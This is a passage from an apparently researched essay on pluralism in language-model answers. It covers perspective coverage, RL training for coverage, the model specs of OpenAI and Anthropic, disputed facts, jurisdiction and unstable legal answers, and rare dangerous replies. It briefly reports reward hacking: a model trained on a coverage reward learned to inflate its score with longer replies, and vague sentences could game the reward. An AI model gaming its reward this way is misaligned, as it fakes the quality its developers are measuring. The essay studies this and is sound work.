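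The bottom row of the table does support it. Almost a third of the viewpoints were not covered by any of the eight models, so a user who consulted all eight would still not have found those views well represented. *POW* (2025) finds a similar gap in politics, using tasks that draw out a model's stances indirectly. Models rarely voiced extreme authoritarian or right-liberal positions, and most seemed unable or unwilling to express the views of the authoritarian left and the liberal right.

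Defenders of sampling worry about this situation, where everyone's summary omits the same views. But sampling would help only if the model could express those views well and at the right frequency, and a model that can't fit a view into a summary probably can't argue for it at length either. Improving the summaries is a more direct remedy.

### Training a model to cover more views

Asking for more perspectives helps only a little. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, got larger gains by rewarding coverage during training. Their training data pairs everyday situations with at least five perspectives each. The model lists perspectives and then summarizes them for the reader, and the reward is

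$$R = 1.5\, r_{\text{cov}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{uniq}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

in simplified form, since the actual rewards rise in steps up to these maximums. Here $r_{\text{cov}}$ is the share of reference perspectives that the reply matches, $r_{\text{uniq}}$ is the share of its listed perspectives that are distinct from one another, and the last term, worth at most 0.2, rewards a consistent layout. For each prompt the model writes several replies, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average.

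A model can easily exploit a carelessly designed reward of this kind by writing a vague sentence about respecting everyone's rights, which resembles many reference perspectives. Fu and colleagues therefore match perspectives one to one, and only when each is the other's closest counterpart. Without the reward for distinctness, the model learned to gain extra matches by writing longer and longer replies. Adding that reward kept the length stable and barely changed coverage.

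On a test of how far a model's replies imply the reference perspectives, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 21.0 out of 100 before training. Instructing it to give several perspectives raised the score to 27.3, and training raised it to 47.2. GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored 39.2 with the same kind of instruction. On an adapted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, which used a model instead of human raters, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.428 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.441.

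The small model therefore loses its lead over GPT-5.4 on questions unlike the training data, although it still improves considerably on the 0.337 it scored with instructions alone. ChatGPT wrote the "human" reference perspectives, which people then reviewed, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these perspectives may favor the values of majority groups. Training on them can teach a model to include more of the views that ChatGPT listed, but it may do little for views that ChatGPT omitted. The reward also doesn't depend on how many people hold each view, so the risk of false balance remains.

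### Persuasion and sameness

What a chatbot leaves out matters more if people adopt the views it expresses. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues reported such an effect in a 2023 paper, *Co-writing with opinionated language models affects users' views*, which Fu and colleagues cite. Writing an essay with a model isn't the same as asking it for advice, so the size of the effect may differ. If advice also moves people toward the model's view, population sampling would push residents toward whichever position was randomly drawn for them. Sampling kept the minority from shrinking in the earlier toy example, but that example doesn't account for whether people would still hold their new view after hearing the other side.

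Fixed replies carry the opposite risk, that everyone hears the same thing. Dhingra describes a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues that named this the "Artificial Hivemind". When they sampled repeatedly from one model, the replies converged on the same ideas, and separately trained models also resembled one another. A resident who asks two chatbots about car-free streets may therefore get the same opinion from both.

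The sameness also spreads to what people write. According to Dhingra, Anderson and colleagues (2024) found that people who used a language model as a creative aid came up with ideas more like one another's. Padmakumar and He (2024) found that essays written with a post-trained model were less varied in meaning than essays written with a base model. The second comparison is more telling because both groups of writers used a model, so the difference points to post-training as a cause.

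On contested questions, it is much less worrying for a million people to read the same fair account of a disagreement than the same recommendation. But the account has to be fair, and if similar models share blind spots, users can't easily find what one leaves out by asking another.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules for their models both favor balanced replies by default. OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as an attempt to help models use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Of the new version's five core values, human agency is the most relevant here. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes it as strengthening people's ability to understand,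 choose and act for themselves.

The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, reports that objectivity remains the default for OpenAI's models. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess that the user would like it. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully follow the new rules. The default dates back to at least February 2025, when OpenAI already wanted its models to avoid steering users with an agenda. Mowshowitz (2026), in the detailed commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also finds the new version close to the old one in philosophy and practice.

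Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, gives more detailed guidance on politics. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy. By default, Claude should lean toward balanced information on political questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer political opinions, like most professionals who deal with the public. It should give the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Businesses that build products on Claude can change these defaults within limits.

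Anthropic also trains for this behavior directly. Since early 2024, it has trained its models on first-person statements of character. In one, the model commits to avoiding strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people disagree, and in another it rules out rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views".

A chatbot that answered the car-free streets question with a randomly chosen one-sided case would break both companies' defaults. A resident could still ask for the strongest argument against expansion, and a researcher could ask for a simulated respondent, because both requests would be explicit. The defaults are less specific about how to present the disagreement. "Balanced information" could mean equal space for all three positions, or space in proportion to their support. An answer that sounds neutral also may not cover the range of views. On the 15 political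 questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that people tended to see models that covered more viewpoints as more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but a bland centrist answer could plausibly seem neutral while leaving out most people's views.

Anthropic asks Claude to offer multiple perspectives only where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and to stay factually accurate on politically sensitive topics. Under these rules, a split in the polls alone doesn't show that a question calls for several perspectives, because people can also be divided over something the evidence has settled.

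## Factual questions: popular belief, evidence and disputed facts

If a model answered questions about the shape of the Earth by sampling from Wagner and Abend's survey shares of 80% round, 10% flat and 10% unsure, then out of 1,000 people who asked, about 100 would be told that the Earth is flat and another 100 that the model wasn't sure. Someone who asked in ten separate conversations would have a 65% chance of being told at least once that the Earth is flat.

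A model that repeats the "unsure" replies also makes an error. Respondents who say they are unsure are accurately reporting their own knowledge, but the model would be misdescribing evidence that leaves no reasonable doubt.

A developer could drop "flat" before sampling, using the kind of reasonableness filter that Sorensen and colleagues suggest. The model would then answer "round" 89% of the time and "unsure" 11% of the time, so about one asker in nine would still get a useless reply. Dropping "unsure" as well would leave only "round", so sampling would have no effect.

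All of this assumes that the model's answers match the survey. Wagner and Abend point out that surveys correct for who responds, while training text has no such correction. Writers seldom mention that the Earth is round or that bananas are yellow, so a model that matched raw text might give the flat-Earth answer at a rate that reflects neither the polls nor the evidence.

### What a majority is evidence of

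The probability that a claim is true depends on the evidence and can differ from the share of people who believe it. Popular belief can be part of that evidence, but its weight depends on how people formed their beliefs.

Take a yes-or-no question where both answers start out equally likely, and suppose that each judge independently gets it right 60% of the time. If $a$ judges answer yes and $b$ answer no, Bayes' rule gives

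$$\frac{P(\text{yes is true})}{P(\text{no is true})} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{a-b}$$

The odds depend on the difference between the two counts, so the same percentage split can mean very different things:

| Who answered | Share saying yes | Probability that yes is true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 independent judges, split 6 to 4 | 60% | 69% |
| 100 independent judges, split 60 to 40 | 60% | 99.97% |
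| 100 people, of whom 60 repeat one source and 40 repeat another, equally good one | 60% | 50% |

The second row is the wisdom of crowds. Wagner and Abend note that when people's mistakes behave like random noise, the majority's share understates the chance that the majority is right. They add that this works only in some domains. The third row shows one way it can fail. If a hundred people have all read the same two websites, their answers amount to two pieces of evidence, and the vote count only measures which website is more popular.

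Even if a model assigns the right probability to each answer, it shouldn't sample from those probabilities. Wagner and Abend discuss a question about Mark Bils's birth date. One model answers "March 22, 1958", and another gives the same date but adds that it may be wrong. If that date is each model's best guess, both should give it every time. The second model should express its uncertainty in the wording of the answer, where the user can see it.

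### Asking the same question twice

On a question with one right answer, two replies that give different answers can't both be right. This lets a tester put a floor under a model's error rate without knowing the answer. If the model errs with probability $e$, the chance that at least one of two replies is wrong is at most $2e$. So if two replies differ with probability $d$,

$$e \ge \frac{d}{2}$$

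Two replies from the flat-Earth sampler differ 34% of the time. From this, a tester who didn't know the Earth's shape could conclude that at least 17% of the sampler's replies are wrong. The true figure is 20%. Consistent replies don't show that a model is right, since a model that always answers "flat" never contradicts itself.

For factual questions, only differences in meaning count. Dhingra distinguishes these from differences in form for factual and reasoning tasks. Two programs can look quite different and both be correct if they produce the same result. Likewise, a model can explain the curvature of the Earth with ships in one conversation and lunar eclipses in the next.

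The leading models of late 2026 still vary in their answers to questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try, and given four tries they always found the right answer at least once. But when every repeat and every variant in a group had to be right, their average fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between a model's best performance and its consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

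These figures exaggerate how often models fail on ordinary questions, because each group started from a question that at least one of five models had failed in testing. Most of the wrong answers (73%) also came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, rather than from gaps in knowledge. Still, the fact that some people miscount mugs too doesn't justify the models' inconsistency. A population sampler would not do well on such a test either. Asked about the Earth four times, it would answer "round" every time in only 41% of trials.

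The worry about sameness extends to facts. In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) warn of "knowledge collapse", in which the range of information available to people shrinks over time. They found that newer models give more varied information than older ones but still less than a web search does. Letting models retrieve documents before answering increased the variety. Retrieval is a better remedy than sampling because it can add true, little-known information, whereas sampling popular beliefs about a settled question adds only mistakes.

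### Where verification and agreement part

Evidence settles the question discussed so far. A developer needs a test to identify such questions. Sorensen and colleagues offer one that counts an answer as correct if it "can be conclusively verified" or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it.

The two halves of the test usually give the same result, as with the capital of France, but passing either one is enough. Many verified answers have no majority behind them. Hardly anyone has an opinion about the thousandth digit of pi, though anyone with a computer can check it. The shape of the Earth is also verified, so it passes even though it is debatable whether 80% is an overwhelming majority.

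The second half of the test fails when nearly everyone agrees on something false. In 1500 almost anyone in Europe would have said that the Sun goes around the Earth, so that answer would have counted as correct, and a model that relied on agreement would have had no reason to mention any doubt. It is safer to let verification overrule agreement when they conflict, and to fall back on agreement only where people are well placed to know. Nearly everyone has felt snow, so their agreement that it is cold is excellent evidence, whereas Europeans' agreement about the solar system in 1500 mostly came from the same few authorities, as in the third row of the table.

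Agreement among people counts for more when a question is about what words mean. Allen and Groth (2025), in *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, observe that people who seem to disagree about a fact are often disagreeing about the meaning of the words they use to express it. One example comes from an audit of test questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). Wikidata, a free database of facts edited by volunteers, lists Mount Ashley under the United Kingdom. The mountain is on South Georgia, a British Overseas Territory and so not part of the UK proper. Two people could know all this and still give different answers because one of them uses "the UK" more loosely. How people use the phrase is then evidence of what an asker means, and a model can simply state the mountain's exact status.

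### Facts on which sources disagree

On some factual questions, neither half of the test gives an answer. Fane and Surdeanu (2026), in *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, argue that such questions can have several legitimate answers, depending on which sources and authorities one recognizes. They collected 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata and checked whether four language models acknowledged the dispute. No model did so reliably, and letting them reason before answering hurt more than it helped.

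The same audit of test questions includes disputes of this type. Wikidata lists Loaita Cay, in the Spratly Islands, under Vietnam, but China and the Philippines also claim it. It lists Cape Plaka, in Crimea, under Ukraine, but Russia has occupied Crimea since 2014. A confident one-word answer is misleading in both cases, though less so for Cape Plaka, because most of the world recognizes Crimea as Ukrainian.

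Population sampling handles Loaita Cay badly because the number of people who back each claim has no bearing on who owns the cay. If everyone in the three countries backed their own government's claim, a model that sampled from their combined population would answer that the cay belongs to China in nearly nine conversations out of ten, because China has far more people. Sampling from all of humanity would add billions of people who have never heard of the place.

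Other disputes have a right answer that the sources don't agree on. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, looked for such disputes in web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. One page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910, and another gives it as August 27. They began with 4,127 conflicts and had a model write two questions about each. They kept a question only if independent, authoritative sources supported both answers and human reviewers approved it, which left 1,094 questions.

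They then tested 32 models on the questions without web access. Even the best, Kimi K3, gave both accounts on only 52.4% of questions. It gave just one on 45.3% and failed outright on 2.4%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well. A conventional test with one accepted answer per question could have missed the problem, because these models nearly always gave at least one of the accounts.

Larger models gave complete answers much more often. In Qwen3.5, a family of open models, the share of complete answers rose from 1.7% in the smallest version to 32.3% in the largest. Training data also mattered. Models were more likely to give both accounts when the less common one appeared more often in the web pages that Pan and colleagues searched. A model may therefore omit a second account simply because few websites repeated it.

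Reasoning helped in this test but mostly hurt in Fane and Surdeanu's study. The two studies used different questions, models and scoring, so both results can be correct. Longer reasoning may help a model recall a second date, but on a contested claim it may also give the model more chances to settle on one side.

Poor memory can't be the whole explanation, though. *WikiContradict* (2024) tested an earlier generation of models on 253 contradictions found in Wikipedia. All the models struggled to reflect the conflict in their answers, even when the prompt contained both passages.

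### Whether facts depend on local standards

Some AI researchers think that disputes like these are the normal case, and they would drop the distinction between fact and opinion. They point out that communities have different standards of justification. One community may accept a claim because a repeatable experiment supports it, another because it follows from a sacred text or because the elders vouch for it. On this view, people call a claim a fact when it meets their community's standard, and those standards are products of culture.

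They support this with research on traditional knowledge. People often follow an elaborate method of preparing food without knowing which steps are essential, which are arbitrary, or why. The same is probably true of the rules people use to judge evidence. If so, an AI developer who sorts questions into "facts" and "opinions" would be imposing one community's standards on all the others. They argue that it would be better not to assume that people will converge on any question, and to concentrate on how people can live together without converging.

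The observation about standards is right, but it doesn't imply that every standard is equally good at finding things out. A community's method for removing the poison from a root works or fails regardless of what anyone believes, and a visitor who skips the essential step will get sick. The research on traditional knowledge therefore counts against the conclusion that all standards are equally good, because it shows that people can be right or wrong about something without being able to justify it. Similarly, airlines plan routes and astronomers predict eclipses on the assumption that the Earth is round, and the predictions come true for everyone.

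The proponents accept that better information could resolve some disagreements, while others come from incompatible worldviews. This is close to the distinction they set out to abandon, and a model needs a similar one to select its answers.

The argument for sampling is stronger when no observation could settle the question. Who owns Loaita Cay, for example, depends on which treaties, maps and courts a person accepts, and a model that relies on one set without saying so has taken a side. But this is a reason to name the standard in the reply. It doesn't support sampling, because a sampled answer would hide the other standards from the asker.

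### Authorities, experts and stated probabilities

What should take the place of population shares depends on why the fact is in dispute.

A model can usefully answer a question about disputed sovereignty by naming the governments that claim the territory. If asked who owns Loaita Cay, it can say that China, Vietnam and the Philippines all claim it, and add who occupies it if it knows. Giving each country a percentage chance of being the owner would be inappropriate, because no further evidence will show that one of them is the true owner.

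Naming an authority also lets a model report a false belief without endorsing it. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026), which proposes a way for databases to record who claims what, gives the example "According to Archbishop Ussher, the Earth was created in 4004 BC". The attribution is true although the claim is false. In the proposed system, a conjecture can later become an established fact, and the database still records who put it forward. A chatbot's answers could likewise separate what some people believe from what the evidence shows.

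Research in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, described in Scimex's November 2025 press release *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, found that language models can't reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact. The tests predate the current models, but if the weakness persists, a reply that mixes popular beliefs with evidence is more likely to go wrong than one that just gives the established answer.

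An expert survey suits an open scientific question. If 85% of seismologists favored one explanation of an earthquake, a user would learn much more from that than from a poll of the public. That percentage would still not be the probability that the explanation is correct. The seismologists' agreement would be stronger evidence if each had checked the explanation independently than if they had all relied on the same two datasets. The model should therefore report that 85% of the surveyed experts favor the explanation, not that there is an 85% chance it is correct.

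When a question has a right answer but the model has only partial evidence, it can state a probability, in numbers or in words. For Mother Teresa, a good reply would give August 26 as her date of birth and mention that some sources give August 27, the day of her baptism. Pan and colleagues' scoring rewards a model for giving both accounts, which is reasonable in a test of memory, but a user who needs the date for a caption also needs to know which one to use.

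Wagner and Abend cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which the probabilities that models wrote out matched their accuracy better than their token probabilities did. Even so, "Probably the 26th" may be more honest than "93%" if the model has no good basis for the second digit.

### When shares prevent false balance

Journalists call it false balance when a report gives two sides equal space even though the evidence strongly favors one. A model makes the same mistake if it answers the question about the Earth's shape with a paragraph for each shape. As a remedy, Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support or the certainty for each answer. On factual questions, it matters a great deal which of the two the model states.

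Suppose a question has two possible answers, the evidence settles it, and a share $s$ of the public accepts the true one. If a model gives both answers equal space, a reader who takes this to mean they are equally likely will assign the truth a probability of 50%. If the model instead reports the public's shares, a reader who treats them as likelihoods will assign the truth a probability of $s$. Reporting shares therefore brings the reader closer to the truth than equal space does only if $s$ is greater than one half. For example, if 60% of the public holds the false belief, the reader who relies on shares will assign the truth a probability of 40%.

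Public opinion on the shape of the Earth is accurate enough for the shares to help. But a reader who mistakes popularity for likelihood would still think there is a one in ten chance that the Earth is flat. Stating the evidence corrects this, and it works just as well when most people are wrong.

The order of the reply matters for the same reason. The reply that Wagner and Abend prefer to sampling begins with what most people believe and never states that the Earth is round. A clearer reply would begin with "The Earth is round", give a reason the reader can check, such as the Earth's curved shadow on the Moon during an eclipse, and mention the minority view only if it is useful.

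An answer about the shape of the Earth often doesn't need to mention how many people think it is flat. A child doing homework, for example, only needs to know the shape. But someone whose brother has just joined a flat-Earth group may well want to know how common the belief is and how its supporters argue for it. If someone asks how many Americans think the Earth is flat, the survey figure is the fact they want, and the right answer is about 10% whatever the context.

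## Legal questions: jurisdiction and unsettled law

Context usually changes the answer to a legal question. Until 2019, Kansas limited the damages an accident victim could get for pain and suffering, while neighboring Nebraska had no limit. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), a study of language models as judges, explains that the Kansas Supreme Court then struck down the limit. Once a model has the state and the date, it can give a victim a definite answer about whether the law limits such damages.

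If a Kansas victim had asked in 2018 whether the limit would survive a challenge, more detail about the victim would not have settled the question, because the answer depended on a ruling the court had not yet made. A lawyer could only have estimated the chances from the state constitution and earlier rulings on such limits.

### A minimum age that depends on the place

A product might have a minimum purchase age of 18 in some places and 21 in others. Of the people who ask a chatbot for the minimum age, 60% might live where it is 18 and 40% where it is 21, without saying where they live. A model that samples its answers in those proportions would be right $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. Always answering "18" would be right 60% of the time, and a model given each asker's location could always be right.

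The policies also differ in the mistakes they make. If 100 of the askers are 19 years old and live in the same proportions, the average results are:

| Policy | Right | Wrongly told they may buy | Wrongly told they may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 60 to 40 | 52 | 24 | 24 |
| Always "18" | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Always "21" | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Answer for the asker's location | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A 19-year-old who breaks the law may have to pay a fine, while one who waits needlessly loses much less. If breaking the law is more than one and a half times as bad as waiting needlessly, "21" is the better answer for a model that knows nothing about the asker, even though it is wrong more often. As with any score for single replies, sampling between the two answers can't do better on average than always giving the better one.

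The model can also state the rule for each place. That works for two places but is unwieldy for fifty, when it is simpler to ask which one applies. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. In the recommended reply, the model offers to explain the usual steps for requesting repairs, but it won't name a deadline for filing until the tenant says where they live and on what date they told the landlord. The date matters because laws change, and *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) studies the errors models make about time when answering questions about statutes.

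### Which country's law models assume

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested what models do when a prompt doesn't name a country. They wrote 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance and discrimination, and gave them to seven American and Chinese models in English and in Chinese, under three sets of instructions. A bilingual annotator then recorded which country's system each of the 2,520 replies assumed.

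With no added instructions, most replies in English compared several countries or stayed general. The American models assumed US law in 29% of their English replies and the Chinese models in 16%. When prompted in Chinese, the American models assumed China's system in 43% of replies and the Chinese models in 62%. An instruction to be helpful and concise made little difference overall. But when Wang and Suresh told the models to give only one answer, 74.5% of replies in English across both groups assumed US law, and 53.3% of replies in Chinese assumed Chinese law. A developer who asks for a single answer to keep replies short may therefore lead the model to assume a jurisdiction the user didn't specify.

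This default is like always answering "18". It may suit most people who write in a given language, but it fails a Chinese speaker in Canada every time. The prompts were also noun phrases, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", which read more like requests for an overview than a worried tenant's question. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used real English queries on many topics, mostly outside law. Three models defaulted to US rules, institutions or norms without any cue in about 9% of replies, and in 13% when they could search the web.

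Wang and Suresh didn't count how often the models asked for the missing country, but evidence on other kinds of missing facts suggests that the models rarely would. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave three advanced models accounts of Chinese civil disputes that left out decisive facts. Only 4.2 to 7.3% of the replies told the user that facts were missing, and 34.4 to 41.3% simply predicted the verdict. A developer can avoid relying on the model to notice that the location is missing. The system in *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and Huang, 2025) makes users select their location before it analyzes anything.

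A model may misstate the law even when it is told the jurisdiction. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 everyday legal problems from Reddit posts and asked three models from late 2024 about each one as if it had arisen in Los Angeles, London and Sydney in turn. Lawyers checked the provisions that the models cited. The rate at which the models misstated the law differed significantly between the cities.

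### Unsettled law as a forecast

Suppose a tenant's boiler has broken, the statute is unclear about who pays, and lower courts have ruled both ways. The tenant wants to know whether to sue, which depends on how the court with authority over the case is likely to rule. If 80% of the public thinks landlords should pay and the court disagrees, the tenant still loses. A model that sampled from an opinion poll would be forecasting public opinion instead of the court's ruling.

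Public usage matters when a case depends on the ordinary meaning of a word. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses the example of whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" under an ordinance that bans vehicles from a park. Some judges have consulted language models on such questions. The paper criticizes this practice for assuming that there is one correct answer and that a capable model can supply it. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) argues that judges should hesitate to trust a system that is wrong a fifth of the time without indicating when. Even a perfect survey of how people use "vehicle" would only be evidence for the court, which might also consider why the town wanted the ban.

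A forecast of the ruling can differ from a poll of the judges, too. Suppose 60% of the judges on a large court favor the tenant, and the court assigns each case to three of them at random. If the judges don't change one another's minds, the tenant wins with probability

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

If the whole court heard the case together, the tenant would be certain to win.

A lawyer would tell this tenant that the chance of winning is about 65%, because the tenant has to decide whether to sue or settle. If the claim is worth $10,000 and a trial costs the tenant $2,000 whatever happens, suing is worth $4,500 on average, and the tenant should seriously consider any higher settlement offer. A sampled answer would lead to a mistake either way. A tenant told "you will win" would turn down $6,000, and one told "you will lose" would accept almost anything.

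The odds depend on how accurately the model reads the earlier rulings, and current models have difficulty with conflicting authorities. On Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, every model scored 6 to 17 points lower on questions that required combining material from different jurisdictions, courts or legal regimes. Once the highest court rules, the odds no longer apply because the question has a fixed answer, as the one about Kansas damages has had since 2019.

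### Equal treatment

Suppose two tenants in the same building have identical leases and identical broken boilers. A model that samples "you will win" 65% of the time gives them opposite advice 46% of the time, and nothing about the tenants explains the difference. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) describes a case that shows how seriously courts take arbitrary decisions. James Shull, a judge in Virginia, decided a hard child-custody case by tossing a coin, and the state's supreme court permanently removed Shull from the bench.

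A chatbot that only gives advice does less harm, since its answer binds nobody. But the tenants may still act on what they read, and one of them may give up a good claim. Random answers also let people ask again until they get the answer they want. If 35% of replies favor the landlord, a landlord who asks five times has an 88% chance of getting at least one favorable reply to show the tenant. The argument for a fair lottery doesn't apply either, since the model can give both tenants the same accurate odds.

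Someone might object that courts already treat like cases differently depending on the judge. Posner and Saran describe an experiment by Klerman and Spamann in which 61 US federal judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the damages from a car accident. The accident happened in one state, and both people lived in the other. Some judges had to apply Wyoming's rule, which selects the law of the state where the accident happened. Others had to apply South Dakota's standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both people lived.

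The judges' decisions matched these intended answers 52% of the time. When South Dakota's standard called for Kansas law, which limits damages, only 18% of judges applied it in one version of the case and 33% in another. Posner and Saran suspect that many judges wanted a badly injured woman to receive full compensation. They also doubt that these judges made a mistake, because the standard leaves room for judgment.

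The fact that judges vary is a weak reason to make a model vary in the same way. Each judge had to reach a view and defend it in writing, whereas a sampler would only copy the distribution of their rulings. Appeals and precedents exist partly to reduce differences between judges.

A better argument for variety is that it could help the law develop. Posner and Saran note a long tradition in legal thought that departures from formal rules can do this. If every chatbot told tenants they would lose, perhaps nobody would bring the case that changes the law. But stating the odds also avoids this problem, because a tenant who is told they have a 35% chance of winning a large claim may have good reason to sue, and knows the risk.

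### How stable models' legal answers are

Models can give different answers to people in the same position even when nobody asks them to sample. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They had a model summarize the facts and each side's best arguments and change the names. They then ran each case 20 times on three leading models of late 2024, with the temperature set to 0. Claude 3.5 named different winners in different runs on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave to the same arguments.

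The split between repeated runs is not a reliable estimate of the odds, so 14 wins in 20 runs does not mean a 70% chance of winning. In the same data, Claude 3.5 gave one consistent answer on 89.4% of the cases but agreed with the real court on only 52.9% of all cases. It can therefore have matched the court on at most 59% of the cases where its answer never changed, although treating the split as odds would have meant certainty about all of them. Consistency is more informative on settled law. Curran and colleagues sampled each answer ten times and found that recurring answers were much less likely to misstate the law.

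Newer models can be perfectly consistent on some questions. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the car accident file 200 times at a temperature of 1, across eight versions of the case. It chose the intended law every time, and so did Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4.1 was consistent too, but it got half the cases wrong because it always applied the law of the state where both people lived, even under Wyoming's rule. If South Dakota's standard does allow either answer, GPT-5's consistent rulings under it made the law look more settled than it is.

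Other recent tests still find some variation at temperature 0. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models grade the same Thai bar-exam essays in three runs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement across runs was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two identical runs divided only 30 of 50 court judgments into the same legal issues.

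Removing the randomness from one model's answers would not guarantee equal treatment, because companies keep replacing their models. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes a study in which Carissa Chen asked 16 commercial models 100 questions of legal interpretation, using more than 800,000 queries, and found the answers inconsistent over time. Two tenants who ask the same question a few months apart may get different advice even if each version of the model always answers that question the same way.

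The way a person argues can matter too. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) took 15 cases that had divided appeal judges in the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups judged who should win. Each advocate argued a randomly chosen side, so only its skill could lead it to win more than half the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of contests, depending on the judge. Judges should be open to good arguments, but a chatbot may give a tenant who writes badly worse odds than a neighbor with the same claim who writes well.

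### One ruling for people with different values

Courts have to give a single answer to people who disagree deeply about what is right. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, argues that the law manages this by applying general rules to particular cases, and that AI developers could learn from it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a ban on vehicles in a park to show that a word has a settled core of meaning and a doubtful fringe. Cars are plainly vehicles, but bicycles and ambulances are less clear. In a doubtful case the judge has to use discretion, perhaps by asking what the ban was for. The decision becomes a precedent, and as precedents accumulate, people can predict how the next case will go.

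The first judge to decide whether bicycles are allowed in the park may face a question that could easily go either way. Once there is a binding decision, later courts follow it, whereas population sampling would allow bicycles in 60% of cases if 60% of residents would allow them.

People can accept such a decision without sharing the values behind it. One resident may want motorcycles out of the park for the sake of quiet, another for the safety of children, and they don't have to settle which matters more. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls these "incompletely theorized agreements". Caputo thinks developers miss these agreements when they ask the public to vote on abstract principles for a model, because the result is vague and the majority's choices override those of large minorities. Caputo proposes instead that a model generate concrete applications of each principle and that people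 mark the ones that fit their understanding of it. Researchers would then look for cases that people with different principles decide the same way.

If that works, a model's answers need to vary less than a survey of people's values would suggest, because one answer can serve people who reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Caputo presents the idea as untested and expects difficulties. A model may mostly generate cases near the core of a word's meaning, where there is little to dispute, and some conflicts really are about higher values. Courts can settle those conflicts because people recognize their authority, losing parties can often appeal, and legislatures can change many of the rules. An AI company has no such mandate, which is a reason for its models to describe these conflicts and let others resolve them.

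## Safety-relevant questions: rare harmful answers and disagreement about harm

A model can describe a conflict and leave others to resolve it only if its reply does no damage in the meantime. Some replies do damage as soon as someone acts on them. Mixing bleach with an ammonia cleaner releases a toxic gas, but suppose 0.1% of a population would say it is fine. A model that samples answers in proportion to that population would give this advice to an average of one in every thousand people who ask.

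### One bad answer in a thousand

Let $p$ be the share of people who would give a dangerous answer and $n$ the number of independent conversations. Each conversation avoids the dangerous answer with probability $1-p$, so the chance that at least one contains it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.001$, the chance of at least one dangerous reply is 63% over $n = 1{,}000$ conversations and over 99% over 5,000. In a million conversations, about 1,000 people would get the dangerous advice. To keep the chance of any such reply below 1% over a million conversations, fewer than about one person in 100 million could hold the dangerous view. No survey can establish that a view is that rare. Even if 0.3% of the population held it, about one in 20 polls of 1,000 people would include nobody who did.

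An average score can hide rare but serious harm. A sampler that gives a right answer 99.9% of the time and a dangerous one 0.1% of the time does more harm than good if a dangerous answer is over 999 times as bad as a right answer is good. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of current evaluation in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*. They argue that when developers add up scores for different qualities, a high helpfulness score can cancel out a severe safety violation, and a good average can hide rare failures.

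### Removing answers and rescaling the rest

Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting a sampler to a window of reasonableness. The developer removes every answer outside the window $W$ and divides the remaining shares by their total, so that they add up to 1 again:

$$r_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in W} p_j}$$

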